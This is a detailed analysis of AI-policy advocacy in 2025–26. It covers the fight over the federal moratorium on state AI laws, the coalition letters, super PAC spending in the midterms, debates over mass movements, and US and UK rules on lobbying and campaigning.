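Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican opponent in the Senate, but she didn't object to every ban. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) revealed on 26 June that she had offered a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws and laws on children's online safety. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on five years, with exemptions for children's safety and for people's names, voices and images. She accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be likelier to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

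The exemptions applied only to state laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That night LawAI published an analysis concluding that the text probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the compromise and argued that it did not affect general consumer and civil rights laws. On Monday several advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to the Senate's leaders. Together with Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the children's group Common Sense Media led a sign-on letter against the compromise. Other groups made separate statements, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes one from a road safety group worried about self-driving cars.

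Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a daily political show, ran a parallel campaign with the conservative lawyer Mike Davis. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes their day. Davis rang Bannon at eight in the morning and asked for the first hour of the show. They urged listeners to call their senators, and Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would back her if she left the deal. Davis also pressed the White House to stay silent. By eight that evening Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal, and an hour later she filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to remove the ban altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about four in the morning on 1 July.

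#### What the coalition did and what Blackburn did

The 99 votes make the opposition look much larger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so even with every Democrat against the ban, its opponents needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Blackburn brought them to 50. Susan Collins joined Blackburn's amendment that night, and Woolf also counts Ron Johnson among the Republican opponents, so the true margin was a vote or two. Once the ban was sure to lose, Republican leaders had no reason to put on record which of their senators had wanted it. Mowshowitz, in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, accepts policy analyst Neil Chilson's claim that the lopsided vote was a way to save face.

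Without Blackburn, opponents would have needed all four of Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins, and Collins signed on only after Blackburn had moved. Blackburn's choice was therefore about as decisive as one senator's can be. Who changed her mind is less clear. Republican staffers and lobbyists credited Bannon and Davis, and so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that could have claimed some of the credit itself. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. Davis says that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators. If all of those went to Republicans, each office got about 170, which would have been noticeable but not overwhelming.

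The legal analysis seems the better explanation, because it undermined the one condition on which she had agreed. She said that evening that the text could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", which the exemptions were meant to prevent. But the calls and the analysis reached her on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. She also had reasons in her home state. Five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, where musicians are a powerful constituency.

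The coalition's earlier work probably mattered more than anything it did on Monday. If governors, attorneys general and conservative think tanks hadn't made opposition respectable for Republicans, Cruz might have had the votes without a deal. Blackburn also had a specific reason to leave the deal within a day, because lawyers who understood the subject were reading drafts on a Sunday night. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz quoted Trump as calling the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never endorsed it publicly. Davis says he advised that silence, but nobody has confirmed that his advice was the reason for it.

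The result is less reassuring for AI safety groups than the vote count suggests. Blackburn accepted the ban while she believed it exempted laws protecting children and artists, even though it would still have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with a large part in the result, but guesses that a ban aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would have passed. That guess can't be tested, but Blackburn's behaviour over the weekend is good evidence for it.

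#### The defence bill and after

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to ban state AI laws, this time through the must-pass defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that on 2 December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban but said he was looking for others. Child-safety groups, Bannon's allies, AI safety groups and left-wing politicians had stayed united. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes this largely to the opening offer, which again gave opponents no serious federal rules in exchange for the ban.

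Nine days later Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened some broadband funds for states with "onerous" ones. The coalition could stop Congress from passing a ban, but the president didn't need Congress's votes to issue an order. The coalition also couldn't make states use the power to regulate AI that it had protected. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's senate opposing a frontier AI bill, and the bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That June the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who wrote to oppose a proposed three-year freeze.

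### Two letters in 2026

Two groups wrote letters in 2026 about the danger from the most capable AI systems, but they asked for different things. In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters asked him to order safety testing of frontier models. In September, 20 organisations asked the Senate to legislate.

| | May letter | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | President Trump | Senators, through the leaders of both parties |
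| Signers | More than 60 people, including Bannon, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, and dozens of pastors and local activists | 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, and five individuals |
| Main demand | An executive order requiring tests and government approval of dangerous models before release | A law with binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and room for stricter state laws |
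| What came next | An order in June that set up a working group | No such law by 1 December, but a voluntary White House accord 13 days after the letter |

Humans First, a conservative group, organised the May letter. The signers compared powerful AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which governments already control, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes their request for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

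The September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), came from a broader coalition and made a more cautious central demand. It asked for enforceable standards and outside evaluation but did not say that government must approve each model. Its signers described whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots as worthwhile but left them out of what they called the minimum. A group that speaks for one political camp can choose a demand more easily than 20 organisations that must all accept it. The difference may also be partly due to the audiences, since a president can act by order but senators have to write a law.

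Only three organisations were involved in both letters. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies signed the May letter, and their organisations signed the September one. Bannon was influential with Trump's voters, but his name might have deterred some of the liberals who signed in September. Separate letters let each camp address its own side, and the few people involved in both could tell each camp what the other was doing.

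Neither letter had got what its signers wanted, at least by the start of December. Trump backed away from a planned AI order the same week as the May letter, after technology executives objected, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). He signed one in early June, which the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) called a step in the right direction while warning that voluntary frameworks weren't enough. The September signers wanted to keep stricter state laws, and they had more success in the House, where Lori Trahan rewrote the preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act in November to keep them. But Democrats had just won both chambers, which explains the rewrite at least as well as a letter to the Senate does.

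### Whether varied coalitions do better

*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2020) found that congressional committees were more likely to consider bills supported by a wider variety of interests. Lorenz used records of the positions that interest groups had taken on several thousand bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and measured how many different kinds of interest supported each one. The number of supporters and the campaign money they gave didn't predict committee consideration in the same way. Lorenz reasons that committees have time for few bills and prefer ones that can survive later stages, and that support from different kinds of groups is a sign that a bill can.

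This gives an advocate reason to value the sheriffs' support over that of another ten safety groups. But Lorenz couldn't assign coalitions to bills at random, so a varied coalition may not be what gets a bill considered. A skilled sponsor with a sensible bill will attract varied supporters and may also persuade the chair to schedule it. A committee can also consider a bill that never becomes law.

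Robin Phinney reached a similar view from studying American social policy in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017). She argues that advocates for the poor, who have little money and few votes to offer, gain influence by working with unlike partners. These partners bring different resources and show legislators that support extends beyond the advocates' usual allies. In the welfare debates of the 1990s, for example, feminist and anti-abortion groups both opposed the "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Feminist groups wanted to protect women's choices, while anti-abortion groups feared the cap would lead to more abortions. Congress left the cap out of its 1996 welfare law and let states decide whether to adopt one.

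Variety can also hurt a coalition. Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five western European countries. Varied coalitions were more likely than coalitions of similar groups to get what they wanted on issues where many groups were active, but less likely where few were. Groups that differ spend more effort agreeing and are more tempted to leave the work to each other, and officials have less need for a sign of broad support when few people are watching.

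The ban on state AI laws drew about as much attention as any issue in technology policy, so the success of a very mixed alliance is consistent with Junk's result. An agency's draft definition of an independent auditor would attract far less attention, and an advocate working on it might do better with three or four groups that understand audits.

Stopping a bill and passing one also take different alliances. In the moratorium fight, opponents only had to agree that the text was bad, and a few Republicans were enough. Mowshowitz doubts that the same people could agree on good rules. Amba Kak, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, says "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". The September letter is some evidence that agreement on a positive programme is possible, but its signers haven't yet had to defend a particular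 clause when offered a deal.

### What partners cost

Partners can ask for changes to the policy. Suppose the advocate's bill has a 20% chance of passing, and a trade association would raise that to 30% if she drops the fines. If the full law is worth 100 and she thinks the law without fines would be worth 60, the bill's expected value falls from 20 to 18 and she should refuse. If she thinks it would be worth 70, the expected value rises to 21. These numbers are rough, but writing them down makes her estimate how much the concession would reduce the law's value, which is easy to overlook when a large organisation has just offered its support.

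Some partners want a different policy. A local group fighting a data centre may join a campaign on AI safety and then ask everyone to back a halt to construction. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk would welcome a halt because it could slow AI development, while others think construction would move elsewhere. An advocate who backs the halt in return for help with audits will have to defend an argument about water and electricity bills, which she may not be able to do.

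Coalition members also inherit each other's enemies. Blackburn helped defeat Cruz's ban, and Cruz chaired the committee that handled her children's safety bill. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) predicted that the fight would make talks on that bill harder. One member's reputation can also affect the others. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. About two weeks later it parted with him, after clips surfaced in which he said the right reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words. An advocate should find out what partners say when they believe their audience is friendly.

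Blurred aims are the hardest problem to notice in a coalition, because the campaign may be going well. A coalition that wins by talking about copyright has built support for copyright, not for its other aims. Almost nobody in the moratorium fight talked publicly about losing control of AI, so senators who voted to protect the ELVIS Act learned nothing that would lead them to support frontier AI audits a year later.

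### The big-tent dispute

Some people in AI safety want to join forces with everyone who has a grievance against the AI industry. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that researchers will never match the industry's money or connections unless they ally with organised groups of voters. He says Congress will act on AI and will listen to whichever constituencies turn up. He argues that worries about jobs, surveillance and children all stem from the unchecked power of a few companies. Sherman, who still works on extinction risk, describes such worries as indirect routes to the same goal.

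In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 Seismic poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. If so few people will protest over existential risk, those who want action on it have little to lose by allying with larger groups that have other concerns.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a clumsy mass movement would waste expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, which he considers the field's best assets. A movement that promises something to everybody may also drop extinction risk when the bargaining starts, because the fewest members care about it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes a related warning that advocates who chase public attention start something they can't control. McCoy replied that such critics don't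 trust ordinary people to understand their own interests.

Potential partners may also have doubts about safety advocates. The AI Now Institute, which wants alliances with unions and environmental groups, complains that talk of existential risk is often remote from people's material lives and hides how the industry works against them. A union that shares this view may accept safety advocates' help against a bad bill but not want them to speak for the alliance.

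The disagreement is partly about which policy people have in mind. Independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help a parent worried about chatbots as well as a researcher worried about losing control, so a large alliance can ask for them without any member misstating its concerns. Supporters of an international halt to frontier development, however, need officials to understand why they fear systems smarter than people, and a partner whose concern is electricity prices will defend the wrong version of the policy. McCoy is right that small groups of experts have passed little, and the moratorium vote is his best evidence. But Blackburn's first deal with Cruz kept the ally's concern and dropped the safety groups', as Leicht predicts. Joining a broad coalition makes sense for advocates who have written down their own clause and have a representative present when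 others bargain over it.

### AI companies as allies

Accepting help from AI companies raises the same questions, with more money involved. Anthropic publicly opposed the state ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked it in the New York Times. The White House was reportedly annoyed with the company for lobbying against its policies, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, so this opposition probably hurt the company in some way. Anthropic also backed California's SB 53. When one developer supports a rule, it is harder for others to claim that the rule is unworkable, and the supporter's engineers can say which tests are feasible.

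One argument against including AI companies is that they can seek favourable terms in return for their support. Large developers may want rules that they already follow and that burden smaller rivals, or weak federal rules that replace stronger state ones. A company can also withdraw its support late, when a bill has come to depend on it. Its executives may also fund the other side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped finance a group that campaigned for preemption during the fight over the defence bill. The signers of the September letter excluded companies and wrote that AI developers can't be trusted to set the rules for public safety.

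Two California bills from the 2025–26 session illustrate this trade-off. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that earned a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Supporters hoped that expert bodies could update safety standards faster than legislators can, and that developers would voluntarily meet those standards to get the protection. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, set out to make AI auditors more accountable through a public register and rules on conflicts of interest, but it offered developers no legal protection.

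Developers have an obvious motive to back a bill like the original SB 813, but that doesn't make it a bad bill. People might be safer with strict certifiers than with a slow public agency, but if developers could choose the most lenient certifier, injured people would lose a way to sue and gain very little. Leicht also worried that lawmakers might grow complacent and lose touch with the technology once private bodies took over the job. A coalition considering such a bill could ask that certifiers take no money from the developers they judge beyond payment for certification, and that a developer lose its protection from lawsuits if it hid a fault.

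AB 1405 is the easier bill for including a company, because the company's support would help and its departure would not weaken the text. An advocate can also benefit from a company without admitting it to the coalition, by asking it to write its own letter of support and show its amendments to everyone. The company then adds its expertise and its name, but does not vote on the red lines or see the partners' fallback position early.

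## Using public pressure and election money within the law

A senator can meet the advocate twice, agree that AI models need outside audits, and then do nothing to advance the audit bill. She may see nothing to gain, because no voter has ever asked her about audits and her staff have a hospital closure to deal with, or she may be afraid of a rich opponent. A third meeting won't help much in either case, since she already accepts the argument.

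The advocate can often find out which problem it is by asking an aide what would have to change. An answer like "She'd need to hear from people at home" suggests that the senator sees no reward, while "Not before the primary" suggests fear. If the aide says that the bill would leave too few qualified auditors, the office has a real objection to the text, and the advocate should answer it before asking anyone to call.

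A group that attacks one candidate can influence many others without spending anything on them, because they fear being attacked too. Suppose the senator thinks that sponsoring the bill carries a 5% risk of a multimillion-dollar attack, and that such an attack would raise her chance of losing her seat by 15 percentage points. Sponsoring then adds 0.75 points to her risk of losing, which she may well accept. If she has just watched a colleague being attacked and now puts the chance of an attack at 50%, sponsoring adds 7.5 points.

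### Four kinds of pressure

| Pressure | What it changes for the official | How it can damage private trust |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and letters from constituents | She learns that people who can vote for her care, and can tell colleagues so | The aide who helped the advocate spends a day answering phones, without warning |
| Press coverage | Doing nothing becomes noticeable, and a reporter may ask for her position | The office suspects that the advocate passed on a private remark |
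| Protest | She sees that some people care enough to give up a day | She associates everyone who works on the subject with the angriest person there |
| Campaign spending | Her chance of keeping her seat rises or falls | If she wins anyway, she and her friends remember who paid for the ads |

Advocates can limit some of this damage by telling a friendly aide that calls are coming and asking whether they would help. They can also keep what they hear in meetings out of press releases. A coalition can leave public criticism to members who don't need meetings with the person they are criticising.

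It is hard to know in advance who those people are. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, and 13 other groups published *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, a letter that pressed several House Democrats by name to reject an endorsement from the AI industry's main election group. One of them was Josh Gottheimer. According to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*, he also belongs to the five-member commission on AI that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, convened. Any group that signed the letter and wants the commission's support may find it awkward to approach him.

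### Calls and emails from constituents

The clearest evidence on constituent contact comes from a field experiment in Michigan, which Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole published in 2015 as *Call Your Legislator*. They randomly assigned state legislators either to receive phone calls from their own constituents in support of an anti-bullying bill or to a control group, then compared the recorded votes. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

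That is a large effect for a cheap tactic, but an experiment in Michigan's 148-member legislature can't measure it precisely. If half the legislators had been in each group and about 70% had voted yes, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been about 7.5 points. Adjusting for party would reduce this, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger than 12 points. The result also may not carry over to an AI audit bill, which has well-funded opponents who can arrange their own calls, because no legislator defends bullying.

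By themselves, emails from ControlAI's British subscribers seem to have won few signatures for its statement. lgonza and a co-writer report that the group's mailing list has over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and that the British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. ControlAI estimates that these emails alone won about 5 to 10 of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed by May 2026, or roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

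The two results aren't comparable. Bergan and Cole give an effect for each legislator contacted, while the British figure is a number of signatures from an unknown number of recipients. If the emails went to all 650 MPs, 5 to 10 signatures would be about 1% of them. If they went to only 50 MPs, it would be 10 to 20%, about the same as the effect in Michigan. The outcomes also differ, since the Michigan legislators voted on a bill and the British ones signed a statement. The Michigan study had a control group, whereas ControlAI had to judge for itself which parliamentarians would not have signed without the emails.

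The difference between phone calls and emails may matter less. In an earlier New Hampshire experiment, published in 2009, Bergan found that emails from an advocacy group's supporters had a substantial effect on legislators' votes on a smoking ban. ControlAI could get its own, better estimate by asking subscribers to write first to a random half of the MPs who haven't signed, then comparing the number of signatures in each half a month later.

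### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the election money in the dispute over AI rules went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they disclose their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest of the AI networks, launched in August 2025 and followed a method that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and helping allies in both parties. The group's advertisements discussed subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, and some didn't mention AI, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

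Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, one of its founders, is a former congressman who has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation. Much of its money comes through Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors and has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but that money can still pay for staff and polling, which frees other donations for campaign advertising. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from donors the public can't identify, although Public First lists transparency as its top aim for AI policy.

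A third network began in June, when technology workers and unions started the super PAC Guardrails Alliance with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its sister organisation, Guardrails Action, wrote to candidates in October and threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

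The table's totals come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its list of Leading the Future's donors comes from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which draws on federal filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards | Strong rules, and no industry money for candidates |
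| Known funders | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic (not for elections); its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million; AI researchers | Technology workers and unions |
| Money | At least $54 million spent | Over $63 million spent, by its own count | $11.7 million raised by mid-October |
| November results | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled | 10 of its 17 candidates won | Two candidates it campaigned against lost |

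The first two networks' totals add up to $117 million. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is probably spending on state races and overhead, which a count of federal seats would miss.

#### Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sataua puts all outside spending on the race at over $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

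Bores lost, but the industry's money may not be the reason. His side outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and nobody has published evidence of how the ads affected the vote. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Although Leading the Future's target, an author of AI rules, was defeated, the seat went to someone who says he wants such rules too.

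The attack also helped its opponents raise money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began giving because he didn't want politicians to be too frightened to speak (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026).

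#### The November results

After June, both networks largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

In the largest exception, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked committee that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost by 46.7% to 51.1% to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana, who lost. The two networks took opposite sides in Florida, where Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on his opponent.

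The winning candidates Public First backed include two state legislators who wrote AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Guardrails Alliance announced in early October that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It spent over $1 million of this against Flint and a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, and both lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, summarizing TechCrunch's reporting). Some Democrats had warned the group that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. That didn't happen in Gomez's district, because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was to his left.

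### What the spending achieved

A high win rate is weak evidence of influence if a group picks likely winners. Common Dreams reports that The New York Times found the four main AI super PACs had spent $52.6 million on safe seats. If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had been in safe seats, with a 98% chance of winning each, and the other eight had each had a 50% chance, about 43 would have won on average without any help. In fact, 41 won, with two races undecided. Public First's lower rate of 10 in 17 doesn't show that its money was wasted, since it may have chosen harder races.

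The national result is another explanation for both networks' losses. Democrats won in places they had not expected to, and most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* treats the election as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors, but it also describes strong national headwinds against Republicans. Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Andrews's nickname for her may have contributed, but a swing that large must have had several causes.

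Earlier research gives some reason to expect little from general-election advertising. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate voters choose in a general election. They found more sign of an effect in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. The AI networks spent most of their money on primaries, so their spending may have changed a few results, but only a comparison with similar races could show which ones.

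Money also didn't reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, says he wants federal guardrails.

The group's greatest influence may have been on candidates it never mentioned. Nobody can count the legislators who thought about sponsoring an AI bill in July and decided against it. By November, legislators probably also feared voters. In a syndicated story that NDTV Profit republished, Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, said that members would now be more frightened of voters than of the industry's money. He has an interest in their believing this, but two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do more harm than good. The senator with the audit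 bill might now put the chance of an attack back near 5%, and might also think that an attack would gain her some votes.

Leading the Future can be useful to its donors even if it wins only a few races, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. The group's spokesman has pointed out that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies also pay people to lobby between elections, and they report the cost to Congress every quarter. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $700,000 to just over $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, more than four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The reports for 2026 are in the Senate's public database, and the full-year totals will be available in late January.

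These totals can't show how much companies spend on lobbying about AI. A company reports one sum for everything it lobbied on, so Meta's $26 million also covers privacy, tax and children's safety. The sum leaves out public advertising, most state lobbying and donations to think tanks.

Election money from the AI industry now exceeds what AI developers spend on their own lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to election groups before the midterms. The total includes Anthropic's gifts, so it covers both sides of the dispute. Leading the Future spent more on Bores alone than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for lobbying in 2025. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, though, and OpenAI's lobbyists don't direct how Leading the Future spends it.

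### Whether to build a mass movement

Advocates who worry about frontier AI disagree about how much to encourage this public anger. Anton Leicht, the commentator who fears that a populist movement would drop extinction risk, also doubts that it would produce good policy. He told Transformer that the few people who follow the subject closely know far more than everyone else, and that he has no solution to this. A message simple enough for a crowd may leave people angry about the wrong thing, and popular policies, such as a halt to data centres, may do little about the most dangerous models.

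Public anger can also turn violent. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and there is no evidence that anyone in the group encouraged it. But officials who remember the news may be slower to answer PauseAI's emails, even if its volunteers have been polite to them.

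People who want alliances with organised voters, such as Alex McCoy of Humans First, reply that years of the private approach have achieved little. Some insiders had similar doubts. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts in about 2024, one of the most common complaints about their own field was that it was too insular. Transformer answers the worry about violence by noting that climate activists have warned the public of catastrophe for decades and there have been few attacks on oil executives, perhaps because activism gives angry people something lawful to do.

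British campaigns offer some evidence for both views. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign in 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Greenpeace volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors before the 2024 election and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but supporters sent candidates only about 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-writer conclude that public enthusiasm is hard to turn into commitments from politicians. They add that, among the campaigns they compared, those that changed the law had large public followings. But they chose well-known campaigns, so their comparison leaves out mass campaigns that achieved nothing.

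The 2026 elections supported McCoy's view that public anger can give politicians a reason to act. Voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and in an October poll about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said that AI super PAC money would make them less likely to support a candidate. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that Guardrails Action commissioned the poll with Data for Progress, so it deserves some caution. Within days of the vote, more than 50 groups sent Democratic leaders a letter that would have carried little weight a year earlier. Led by Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and The Tech Oversight Project, they asked the leaders to appoint only committee chairs who refuse money from industry super PACs. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries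 To Freeze Big Tech Allies* also lists binding safeguards and protection for state laws among the groups' conditions.

But the winning message was mostly about data centres, electricity bills and billionaires, roughly as Leicht predicted. Holzman reports in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* that after the election Guardrails Alliance sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo on how to talk about AI and data centres. Senator Jon Ossoff did mention extinction risk in his victory speech, and about 60% of voters in the October poll agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. But agreeing with a pollster is easy, and these voters may not reward a member of Congress who spends a year on model audits.

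Leicht's case is stronger on partisanship. The executive director of Guardrails Alliance has urged Democrats to take up the issue boldly and calls Republican leaders out of step with the public. That may be good advice for Democrats, but any AI bill will need Republican votes, and Republicans have less reason to vote for one if the issue is associated with Democrats. An advocate can use the public's anger without making the issue more partisan by asking people in Republican districts to call their legislators about one clause, and by avoiding speeches against billionaires.

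### What the law allows

In the United States, the limits depend on the type of organisation. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, including by endorsing, donating or publishing material that favours one side. It can hold a forum for all the candidates, and its staff can campaign in their own time if they don't use its name or money.

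The same charity may lobby for laws within limits. The default rule allows lobbying only if it is not a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, and neither Congress nor the tax authorities have said what percentage counts as substantial. Most charities can instead file a one-page form to choose the spending limits in section 501(h). The calculation below is for a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work.

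| Part of the budget | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$250,000** |

No more than a quarter of the total, or $62,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a specific bill. For larger charities, the total limit rises by 5% of additional spending, up to $1 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than half over four years.

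Only spending counts towards these limits, so volunteers' calls don't count, but the cost of organising them does. If an employee on $100,000 a year spends half her time pressing staffers to pass the audit bill, $50,000 of her salary counts, plus a share of the office costs. Spending on a balanced study of audits doesn't count, even if the study reaches a conclusion about a bill, provided that it gives the facts fully and doesn't urge readers to contact legislators. Spending on a comment on an agency's draft rule doesn't count either, because the tax code treats only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying.

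An organisation that wants to do more can set up a 501(c)(4) non-profit, as Public First and Guardrails did. This kind of non-profit can lobby without a spending limit and take part in elections as long as electoral work isn't its main activity, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. Foreign citizens who live abroad can brief a senator, but they can't give to any of these groups for use in American elections.

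Federal lobbying registration is a separate duty. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and at least one employee qualifies as a lobbyist. An employee qualifies if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. The organisation then files quarterly reports on its lobbying spending and the issues it lobbied on. States have their own rules, and some require registration much sooner.

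Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants, so Google's and ControlAI's own staff don't have to join it. British charities can campaign for a change in the law that serves their purposes but can't support a party or candidate. Groups that spend more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning before a general election must notify the Electoral Commission.

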